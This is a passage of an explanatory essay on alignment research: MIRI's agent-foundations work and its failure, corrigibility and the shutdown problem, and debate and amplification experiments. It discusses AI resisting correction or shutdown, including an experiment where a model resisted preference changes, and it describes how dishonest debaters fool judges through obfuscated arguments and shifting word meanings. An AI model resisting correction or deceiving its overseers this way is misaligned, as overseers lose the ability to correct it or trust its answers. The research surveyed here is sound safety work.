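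Logical induction answered much of one question on the 2014 list, but most of the others stayed open. Five years into the agenda, Demski and Garrabrant were still surveying obstacles to describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about in *Embedded Agency* (2019). So MIRI could solve hard problems it had set itself, but so slowly that it was difficult to say when it would finish the list or how the answers would reach the people building AI.

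### The failure MIRI announced in 2020

MIRI moved much of its effort to new directions in early 2017, but described them in detail only in November 2018, in a document that Rob Bensinger shared on the forum LessWrong (*On MIRI's new research directions*, 2018). It was looking for new foundations and running experiments on some specific alignment problems. In December 2019 it still reported "steady progress", but was disappointed with the concrete results.

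A year later Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in the organization's annual update that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether it failed because MIRI had carried out the work badly, because the domain was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed (MIRI, 2020).

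These causes would have different implications for other programs. If MIRI carried out the work badly, another group could try the same idea, and rival programs can learn little from the failure except which mistakes to avoid. If the theory was flawed, the failure counts mainly against programs that share it. If the domain was too difficult, the implications depend on which domain we mean. Inventing a replacement for gradient descent could be extremely hard without making AI trained with gradient descent any harder to align. But if the difficulty lies in understanding how a capable mind works at all, most other approaches may face it too.

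This failure is undiagnosed, and we can't be sure that the program was well run. With the illustrative numbers from the earlier worked example, it should lower our estimate of a rival approach's chance of success by less than a fifth. Outsiders can't refine that estimate by looking for the cause themselves, because the research was private.

Slow progress also mattered because Soares thought the field had a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as generally capable as people. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the project. Others left or moved to different work. MIRI reasoned that a rescue would take time away from looking for a better plan.

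Meanwhile, public work close to agent foundations continued. In the same update, MIRI highlighted Cartesian frames, Garrabrant's way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. It also highlighted infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be false.

### The end of the agent foundations team

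In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported both programs on a smaller scale while it looked for something more promising. At the start of 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful that the public and policymakers would listen.

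Timelines had also shortened. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, and one person answered 52.

The agent foundations team left in June 2024, again because of timelines. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. According to MIRI, senior staff considered giving it a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship, before deciding it was best to part ways.

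In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein expected solutions to their research problems to help whether advanced AI was ten years away or a hundred. The 2024 decision doesn't contradict this, because a solution could still be very useful even though MIRI's leaders no longer expected anyone to find one in time.

Short timelines do not seem to be the only reason MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations. MIRI was campaigning for a halt, which would give slow theoretical research the time it needed. When people raised this on LessWrong, a MIRI staff member replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although the staff member thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI's leaders seem to have doubted that the program was the best use of their money and attention, even if there were more time.

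Not everyone at MIRI considers the program a failure. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee giving a personal opinion called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a large research push in "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The program began in 2017, so the employee may have meant a later phase or a different effort. Influencing how people discuss agency is a less ambitious goal than MIRI's original one, which was to make advanced AI easier to align.

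### Work on the same problems since 2024

Agent foundations research continued after the team left MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that he would continue his main line of research, "tiling", which asks when an agent that can modify itself will preserve some chosen property, such as safety. The agent may change almost everything else about itself, so the difficulty is knowing when to trust a mind you can't predict in detail. Demski wants to apply the answer both to people's trust in AI and to AI systems' trust in their successors. He also thought that secrecy had slowed MIRI's research by depriving it of feedback. New employers have appeared too. Richard Ngo mentions in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that an organization called Resolution offered him a job in agent foundations research but later withdrew the offer.

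Some newer tiling work tries to relax unrealistic assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned notes, considers an agent that is slightly wrong about which action its future self will judge best. The error carries through to the final result without growing, but unless it shrinks toward zero as the agent learns, it will remain an obstacle to tiling.

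Computer scientists have also returned to self-modification. In 2026 Nada Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposed that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that properties of the whole system could be proved. She argues that progress in software verification and large language models makes the idea worth revisiting. If a fixed checker verified each proof, the system would never have to prove that its own reasoning is sound in general, which is the step that Löb's theorem blocks. However, the system could not modify the checker itself.

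On corrigibility, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has restated the shutdown problem for academic decision theorists. He describes it as more of an engineering problem than a philosophical one, but thinks philosophers should work on it. In 2025 he proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which shutdown comes after the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer one five-year outcome to another, but would have no preference between a five-year outcome and a ten-year one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It would then have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown, and he argues it could still be useful.

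Soares and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a solution might require giving up utility maximization altogether. Thornley gives up only part of it, the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Like the fixed-probability rule that Arbital describes, his agent ignores the actual chance of a shutdown. The asteroid example is therefore a natural test of whether his agent would gain anything by arranging to be shut down whenever things go badly.

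## Did MIRI's failure justify pessimism about other methods?

MIRI's failures justify only a little pessimism about other methods, and MIRI seldom claimed that they justified more. Its leaders doubted rival approaches before their own research failed, for reasons they thought would hold whether or not that research succeeded. The main exception is corrigibility, where MIRI has treated its failure to find a solution as evidence that the problem is hard for everyone.

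### What MIRI said in 2020

When MIRI announced that its 2017 program had largely failed, it added that losing hope in this research "hasn't reduced our pessimism about the field of alternatives". MIRI meant that its failure gave it no reason to think better of other methods. It did not infer from that failure that they would fail too.

That much is reasonable, since failing to find a replacement for gradient descent gave MIRI no new reason to trust gradient descent.

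MIRI's pessimism also predated the announcement. In August 2019, Christiano guessed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that people at MIRI thought aligning prosaic AI was "probably impossible". The 2020 statement gave no arguments for this view, so outsiders could learn from it that MIRI was pessimistic, but not whether the pessimism was justified.

### Soares's test

Soares gave his reasons in July 2022, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He judged more than a dozen plans by whether they addressed one difficulty he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work well far outside its training situations, but that its good behavior will not carry over in the same way.

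His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, and it gave them desires, such as hunger, that usually helped them do so. Then people became capable enough to invent birth control. Most of their new abilities came from culture and textbooks, which natural selection could not directly correct.

A plan passes the test if achieving everything its supporters hope for would teach us more about how to keep a very capable system aimed at a goal we chose. A plan that is unlikely to succeed can still pass. For example, Soares doubted John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, which looks for concepts that very different minds would share, but he welcomed it because success would solve a large part of the problem.

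**Truthful AI** is a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful. If it worked, people could ask a system whether it was plotting against them. Soares compares this with a simpler goal, turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, since it is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, but he thinks nobody knows how to build a system that would still pursue even this goal after the turn. Truth is harder to define because it depends on what the operators believe and on which ways of translating an AI's concepts into human ones count as manipulation. So he thinks the plan assumes a solution to a harder version of the problem. The plan would pass if its supporters had a reason to think that truthfulness survives the turn better than other goals do, but he had not seen one.

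Cotton-Barratt, who had worked on the proposal, replied that it was never meant to solve this problem. He hoped that standards of truthfulness would leave society better prepared for hard challenges, and that the topic would attract talented people to questions that overlap with alignment. He agreed that he was not working on the hardest part but disputed that he had missed the point. He said he couldn't yet see that part clearly enough to work on it directly.

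**ELK** gets a longer treatment. In the version Soares considers, developers train a second system alongside the main model to report what the model knows, then use the reports to find bad behavior and train it away. He raises three objections:

1. The model's new abilities may not come from gradient descent, in which case further training may not be a quick way to correct them.
2. The model may invent concepts that the reporting system cannot read. Someone who had scanned animal brains throughout evolution might understand the visual cortex very well and still be unable to interpret a human thinking about topology.
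3. If the reporting system does keep up, it must be very capable itself. Developers then need to know that it will stay honest through its own sharp left turn, which is the problem with Truthful AI again.

Christiano replied that ARC already studies ways a model might gain abilities without gradient descent, such as searching for good plans internally or working out better ways to think. Some of these create real problems, but he saw none that fundamentally changed the task. He asked for a specific example of what a model might be computing when the reporting system stopped working. He also pointed out that existing proposals fail for more basic reasons, so Soares can't have inferred the sharp left turn from how they failed.

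The survey's central premise comes from a theory of how AI will develop, supported by an analogy, and the failure of MIRI's research plays almost no part in it. Soares mentions his own failure only in a footnote, where he says he tried to solve the problem for a few years and "wasn't all that good at it". If that is why he failed, his failure is not evidence about anyone else's plan.

He sorted the plans roughly as follows:

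| Soares's judgment | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve part of the central problem | 3 | Research that MIRI supports, such as Garrabrant's and Kosoy's |
| Could help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations | 1 or 2 | Natural abstractions; very ambitious interpretability |
| Could add a little safety if other research solved the central problem | 2 | Current interpretability; teaching AI to extend human concepts to new situations |
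| Assumes the problem away or tries to avoid it | 9 or more | Truthful AI; ELK; agreements between AI developers |

MIRI's own researchers do best on this test. Soares says this is no coincidence, because MIRI funds, or offers to fund, most of the people whose work he thinks would help. Even so, he expected such research to need about a century at the pace of the previous decade. He also thought the problem was only "normally hard" and that the field was doomed mainly because so few people were working on it. MIRI's failure would be an odd basis for that view, since MIRI had been working on the problem.

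One weakness of the survey is that most of its dialogues are with imaginary versions of other researchers, and Soares did not check most of them with the people concerned. One reader wrote that he would be embarrassed to publish criticism of invented paraphrases. A larger problem is that Soares does not expect much more evidence about the turn to arrive before it happens, which leaves both him and people who reject his premise with little to wait for that might change their minds.

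### Christiano's objection

Yudkowsky used MIRI's failure as evidence. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that corrigibility runs against the nature of goal-directed reasoning. He added that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown.

Christiano answered the list the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. His eleventh disagreement was that Yudkowsky's confidence rested largely on his own experience working on the problem. Society had spent very little effort on alignment in total. Christiano also thought that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. If so, MIRI, like the tiny project in the earlier worked example, was likely to fail whether or not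 corrigibility was workable, so its failure is only weak evidence against corrigibility. Christiano concluded that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is", not that it is easy.

He had made a similar argument in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts. In his experience, people often make no progress on a problem in a few attempts and then solve it within ten years. He thinks many typical problems about algorithms are impossible, but most of the rest take one, ten or a hundred years of work. Clean, solvable problems that remain unsolved after enormous effort are rare in his view, though he mentions factoring large numbers as one that has gone unsolved for a long time.

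In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano himself gives a reason why this comparison is weaker than it looks. Researchers in other fields tend to choose problems that seem just within reach, but people chose alignment because it was important, without making sure it was solvable. The track record of problems in other fields may therefore make alignment look easier than it is.

His thirteenth disagreement is that Yudkowsky moves too quickly from "this technique does not solve the problem right away" to "research on this technique won't help". Researchers need only one working version to show that an approach can work, but a critic who says it can't has to rule out the versions that future researchers might come up with, or at least explain why the objection will be hard to overcome.

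In adversarial training, testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. But a model might misbehave only when it sees something that is easy to recognize and almost impossible to produce, such as the factors of a certain enormous number, so the testers could never show it that input. In 2019, Christiano agreed that this is a real obstruction to the simple method. He suggested getting around it by testing the model on stand-ins for inputs that nobody can construct, or by using interpretability to see that its behavior depends on such a condition.

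As Christiano tells it, people at MIRI answered that neither idea got at the essence of the problem. He asked whether their notion of the essence came from seeing plausible solutions fail. They more or less said yes, but he thought hardly any plausible solutions had been proposed yet. We have only his side of the exchange, but if he is right, MIRI was generalizing from a few early attempts to the whole field.

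Christiano's objection is much less effective against the rest of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky says in the preface that none of the difficulties are impossible to overcome in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He worries about the deadline, and that developers must succeed on the first try with a system capable of killing everyone. That few people have worked on alignment is not much comfort if there is little time left for more people to start.

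Christiano agrees about the first critical try but disagrees about how much people can learn beforehand from experiments on weaker systems. He thinks they can learn a lot. MIRI's failed mathematics provides very little evidence about who is right.

### An obstacle that carries over

MIRI could argue better against a rival method by naming an obstacle and showing that the method runs into it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses one such argument, against CHAI, Stuart Russell's alignment group at Berkeley. CHAI wants to build AI that tries to satisfy human preferences while being unsure what they are. Such an AI has a reason to accept correction, because a correction tells it something about what people want. MIRI objects that this reason disappears as the AI becomes more certain.

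For example, suppose a plan is worth 10 if people would like it and −10 if they wouldn't, asking them subtracts 0.2 either way, and they veto any plan they dislike.

| AI's confidence that people would like the plan | Expected value of acting without asking | Expected value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.7 |

The AI asks people what they want when it is 60% sure, but goes ahead without asking when it is 99% sure. This is harmless if its confidence is justified. But if the AI started with a mistaken idea of how people's behavior reveals their preferences, it could become confident and wrong, with no reason to listen when people tell it that it is wrong.

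MIRI may have noticed the difficulty in CHAI's plan because it had met the same one in its own attempts to design an agent that learns preferences. But anyone can check the argument without knowing whether MIRI's research succeeded. The argument applies only to an AI that values correction purely as information, and it leaves open whether developers could keep the AI uncertain enough or give it some other reason to defer.

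### A different lesson from the same failure

Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI has supported, expects her own work to solve some of the problems MIRI failed to solve, although not the problem of formally defining corrigibility. In her review of Christiano's reply for LessWrong's retrospective on the posts of 2022, she sympathizes with his complaint that Yudkowsky is overconfident. She divides the field into "Prosers", such as Christiano, who lean toward experiments on existing kinds of AI, and "Poets", who want more theory first. She counts herself and, with some reservations, Yudkowsky among the Poets.

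She criticizes Christiano for treating formal proof as a model of reasoning in general, a mistake she also finds in much of MIRI's research. A reader can check a formal proof one step at a time without understanding the whole. Iterated amplification similarly relies on people judging small pieces of work separately, which gives an AI less room to mislead them.

Kosoy thinks most reasoning does not divide up like this. People try things, in reality or in their heads, then build models that explain the results and use those models to decide what to try next. To follow a complicated informal argument, a reader may first have to learn what is in effect a new language, and nobody can learn a language from one small fragment. She expects ARC's work on heuristic explanations to fail for the same reason, though she rates it far above most alignment research and thinks it is worth trying.

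Kosoy's inference is more useful than "MIRI failed, so others will" because she names a cause and says which other methods share it. If she is right, debate also has a serious problem, because its judges see only a small part of the argument. The recent success of debate training that Kenton and colleagues report is only weak evidence against her view, because they used mathematics problems, where checking a single step is unusually informative.

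But this mistake probably doesn't explain why MIRI's research stalled. It fits the work on trusting a successor, where the agents act only on proofs, but not logical induction, which replaced proof with something like market prices. The shutdown button problems came from the agent's incentives. Kosoy's objection to iterated amplification would be about as strong if MIRI had never existed.

In a comment on the review, Yudkowsky rejected part of her description of him. He does not believe that people can solve the problem on paper, or by adjusting systems too weak to be dangerous and hoping that the good behavior carries over to stronger ones. His advice is to "back off and augment", meaning that humanity should stop and make people more intelligent before continuing. When someone asked how these people would solve the problem, he replied that they could do it however they liked, once they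 stopped expecting success from things that sometimes fail. He had guesses, but said that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment further, which another reader found coy.

The comment clarifies that Yudkowsky expects every method, including MIRI's, to fail in the hands of people as they are now. He is commonly misunderstood as saying that only MIRI's kind of work is sound, a view that MIRI's failure would count against. The failure is consistent with his actual view but adds little support for it, because ambitious research usually fails and his critics would have predicted much the same result. A clear success would be much more informative.

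### Corrigibility again in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a long online supplement. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a LessWrong post, reprints three parts of the supplement and quotes from memory a sentence that MIRI cut from an earlier draft. The sentence described the intuitions MIRI gained from its corrigibility research as "the real reason for our particularly strong confidence" that the problem is hard. The post says the sentence belonged in the book, because readers would otherwise wonder where so much confidence came from.

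Part of the published argument for pessimism would hold even if MIRI had never studied the subject. An AI with almost any goal will achieve more of it if nobody changes the goal, so it has a reason to resist correction. The skill that lets an AI get around practical obstacles can also help it get around safeguards.

The other part does come from the failed search. MIRI held workshops for mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, and nobody came up with a really good idea. MIRI now concedes much of Christiano's point about effort, saying the world has not worked nearly as hard on this as on string theory. But it argues that if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix its mistakes, a simple version should show up in simple mathematical models. Instead, each proposal gave the agent either a reason to interfere with the button or distorted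 beliefs about it. MIRI expects real-life complications to make this worse.

This is better evidence than a bare failure, because the attempts failed in related ways that anyone can examine. How far it applies to real AI depends on whether the simple models share the features that matter there, and most of the critics who replied to the post disputed that they do. One pointed out that MIRI's 2015 paper covers only agents that maximize expected utility, a restriction that Thornley's proposal for shutdown partly drops. A commenter who defended MIRI's approach called expected utility maximization the best available theory of rational agents and said that its implications are bad. Others replied that people, companies and language models all routinely depart from the theory, so being the best available does not make it a good guide.

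Another commenter, who had discussed the subject with Soares, said that adequate support for the book's claim would be something like 20 papers, each starting from different or weaker assumptions, with theorems showing when corrigibility is impossible and how to get around the result. He compared the present evidence to an older argument from learning theory that large neural networks are so flexible, by one standard measure, that they should memorize their training examples and do badly on new ones. In practice, they often do well on new examples.

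Experiments on AI models also provide some direct evidence, though people disagree about what it means. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, resisted having its preferences changed, and says that informed people had predicted this since the 2000s. A critic replied that, according to a follow-up study, other models of about the same ability often did not behave this way, so the behavior is not simply a result of greater intelligence. Unlike the workshops, such experiments can test the claim on real systems.

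MIRI's staff disagree about what to conclude from the failed search. Max Harms, a researcher there, agrees that corrigibility conflicts with drives that most goals would give an AI. But he thinks a roughly corrigible AI may also tend to become more corrigible, because it would help its operators find and fix its remaining flaws. He doesn't know which effect is stronger and doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure. He suspects they haven't engaged with his work partly because they were busy with their book and partly because his work didn't persuade them.

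Harms thinks a corrigible AI may be possible to build without a major theoretical breakthrough, although this depends on so many assumptions that he would not bet his career on it, "much less the world". He agrees with his colleagues that nobody should be building superintelligence now. But in an interview with Robert Wiblin after the book came out, he argued that the only safe design is an AI with no goals of its own beyond deferring to its operators, and that no AI company is working on one.

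## What did the early debate experiments mean for related methods?

The early debate experiments exposed an obstacle that probably affects iterated amplification too, because both methods break hard questions into easier ones. The researchers who found it said that amplification was also at risk and explained why, which MIRI did not do for other methods when it gave up its 2017 program. Theorists have since found a way around the obstacle for some debates, but their solution relies on an opponent, which amplification doesn't have.

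### The promise of a perfect debate

People can often judge an answer they could not have produced, but some answers have flaws too subtle for them to notice. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to expose these flaws.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveler doesn't have to consider every fact about both places, because the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both sides argue as well as possible, the result is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go players is stronger by watching them play one game. This depends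 on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Irving and colleagues studied how far debate could go in theory by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps such a program takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the steps grow with the square of the length, a question of 100 symbols takes about 10,000 steps, whereas a program that tried every combination of 100 zeros and ones would need about 10³⁰ steps.

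On its own, such a judge can settle only fairly easy questions. If one AI system supplies an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. Each further round of objection and reply extends the range of questions the judge can settle. If longer questions can have longer debates, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

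Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large for it to check directly. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ this takes about 1,000 rounds, even though the range contains far more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

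But Bob has to know which half contains the false count. He always does in the theorem, because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Their one experiment was much simpler. Two agents revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that had to identify it. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

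### Tricks and countermeasures

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes tests of debate that they ran with people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Debaters who understood some physics stood in for advanced AI. One argued honestly for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, in front of a judge who knew less than either. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

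The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. It chose this high target because honesty should have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small statistical edge would not show. The team also thought that if no set of rules could get human experts to give laypeople honest answers, it would probably be hard to train honesty into AI systems that know more than any human.

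At first the debaters wrote free text, and the debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. So the team made debaters state separate claims and choose one to examine in the next round.

Dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous language. For example, there are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A debater who says there are five could claim that three of them are no greater than 5 and that two are "between 5 and 10". If the opponent attacks the second claim, the debater can say that "between" includes 5, which makes the claim true. If the opponent objects that this counts 5 twice, the debater can say that "between" excludes it. Debaters used "the iceberg" the same way in the physics debates, sometimes including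 the air bubble and sometimes not.

The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. Human debaters can't be copied, but a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can stand in for the copy. In theory, cross-examination also extends the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which experts believe is larger.

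By the time of Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in 2020, the rules dealt with several tricks:

| Dishonest trick | Rule that counters it |
|---|---|
| Avoid giving precise answers | Debaters state separate claims, and the next round examines one of them |
| Make true claims that together give a false impression | Debaters may argue about whether the claims support the answer |
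| Change the meaning of a word | Cross-examination |
| Keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater pays points to choose the next topic |
| Overstate how likely something is | Points depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The last rule is necessary because overconfident debaters would otherwise usually win. If an event has a 98% chance of happening, a debater who gives it 99.99% will look better than an honest opponent who gives it 98%, 98% of the time.

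### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

One strategy, the obfuscated argument, still worked under all these rules. It is an argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. In 2020 nobody could work out which two, but fast tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors.

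Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors apart from itself. The honest debater says that it does, because a test shows that it isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But if the dishonest debater chooses X well, the honest one doesn't know which to attack. An honest debater who could reliably tell which claim was false, for this range and for every smaller range that followed, could factor the number. The dishonest debater can also say that the proof about the test contains a mistake that is too hard to find.

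Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust an argument that so obviously depends on a hard search. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every one they had been studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it can't imply something false, so the second claim is false. If A is false, only the first claim is false. The debater then defends both claims in the same way, using new statements, which produces four claims, one of them false. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims and still only one error, so a random check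 would almost certainly miss it.

The judge sees nearly the same thing whether an argument is honest or dishonest. Every step of the honest argument is correct when checked, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. Honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two for comparison, and one already had around 30 parts with less than half of it expanded. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final point, and it seemed unreasonable to ask that of them. Even that might not be enough, since someone who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them are right.

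An honest physicist may find the other side's approach suspicious, often because they have solved many similar problems, but they can't turn that experience into an argument a layperson could check.

The obstacle greatly reduces what debate can achieve in theory. The PSPACE result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power because they would always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, we can trust only conclusions in roughly the class MA (Merlin-Arthur). In this class, Merlin supplies a proof and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices. The proof therefore has to be short enough to write out in full. If we had enough computing power to check all of it, we could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate human judgment look for errors.

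Barnes and Christiano noted one important exception for arguments that fail only if many of their steps are wrong, because random checks can find an error in them. Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person but short compared with the computation used in training.

### Why the problem reached iterated amplification

Amplification relies on the same kind of tree. For the vacation question, one copy of a model might look up flights, another the climate and a third the travel rules. Each new model learns to imitate a person working with copies of the previous one, so after enough rounds the latest model should answer as a very large team of people would.

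In the comments on *Debate update*, its author briefly explained that amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question into parts, some of which the model can't answer. For example, amplification might split a question about the factors of RSA-2048 into whether it has one below X and whether it has one above X. The model finds none in either range and answers "no" to both, so the combined answer is wrong, and the next model learns to repeat it. Nobody can always tell such a tree of subquestions from a good one without expanding all of it. The author promised a fuller post, but a later reader could not find one.

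The people splitting questions in amplification are trying to help, so bad splits could be rarer than in debate. But there is no opponent with a reason to object to the bad splits that do occur.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Barnes said that the team had constructed a number of these arguments and looked them over, but had not robustly shown the problem by experiment. She was pessimistic herself but doubted that other people should necessarily be convinced. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate might require too much computation. The experiments added the finding that people could often exploit this in ordinary language.

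The experiments never tested amplification, but they did test something that both methods assume. Debate was the easier way to test it, since a debate needs only two debaters and a judge, whereas Barnes estimated that an amplification tree with 30 questions would need 30 people who hadn't seen the rest of the tree. The inference from debate to amplification rests on their shared structure, which anyone can inspect. In terms of the earlier worked example, the debate result is closer to a failure with a diagnosed shared obstacle than to an unexplained failure. We should discount the inference somewhat, because the diagnosis was informal and Barnes and Christiano said only that the problem "might" be important for both methods.

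### From checking arguments to trusting what a model has learned

Barnes and Christiano distinguish between what we work out step by step and what we learn from many examples. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, but many of an AI model's answers come from patterns in its training data.

Suppose a model has learned that using energy to solve a certain kind of physics problem works better than adding up forces. To defend this in a debate, it could claim that the approach worked on the first half of its training examples and on the second half, and invite its opponent to challenge either claim. But neither debater will remember how well the approach did on each example, so they are again arguing about a tree of claims that is too large to search.

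So they turned to what they called learning the prior, and later imitative generalization. Barnes explained it to Filan with pictures of dogs. If every husky in the training pictures is standing on snow, an ordinary model may learn that snow means husky and then fail to recognize a husky on grass. Imitative generalization would instead search for written instructions that let people label the training pictures correctly and that people also find plausible. People who know roughly what dogs are would prefer "large, fluffy and wolf-like" to "has snow in the background". They would then use the best instructions to label new pictures, and a model would learn to imitate their labeling.

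For harder subjects, the instructions could be too long for anyone to read, so people would need debate or amplification to evaluate them. The new method therefore supplements the old ones. But Barnes said no version of it yet seemed likely to work in practice. The main difficulty was finding a form for the knowledge that people could understand and that was about as easy to train as a neural network.

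The obstacle changed the direction of their research, but it did not show that the new direction was easier. Barnes told Filan that debate now looked "significantly less powerful than we were hoping", and she had stopped working on it. Christiano went on to study eliciting latent knowledge at ARC.

### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

Other researchers kept testing debate, mostly with reading comprehension. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for two answers to a hard question about a text, followed by a round of counterarguments. These readers did about as well as readers who saw no arguments.

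Results improved when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues with human debaters, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is right half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. In a larger study that Zachary Kenton led the same year, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But when the debaters had no hidden text to quote, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than they did alone.

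The early debate experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win debates. A 2023 attempt to train debaters to win did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first significant improvement from such training.

These experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a debater who can quote the decisive sentence of a short story can easily show where a false argument goes wrong. Irving later said that most of the follow-up experiments were too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments. The debate experiments also provide little evidence about amplification, because they measure how much a judge gains from hearing two sides.

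In 2024 theorists found a version of debate that avoids obfuscation, but it requires the debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge. A person then needs to check only a small part of it. For a large piece of software, the debaters would have to document how and why every part works. Researchers had originally hoped that a debate would need to explore only one path through a tree of arguments too large to write down, which this version doesn't allow.

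### Letting the honest debater be unsure

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduces a protocol in which the honest debater no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and says which. She earns points only if she gets the direction right. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round a human judge decides whether it is true.

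In the factoring example, Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows from the fast test that a factor exists, so he can say so and give each range the same probability of containing it. To earn a reward, Alice would have to show where Bob's estimates are wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either, so her expected reward is close to zero.

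Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the full theorem. It has two parts:

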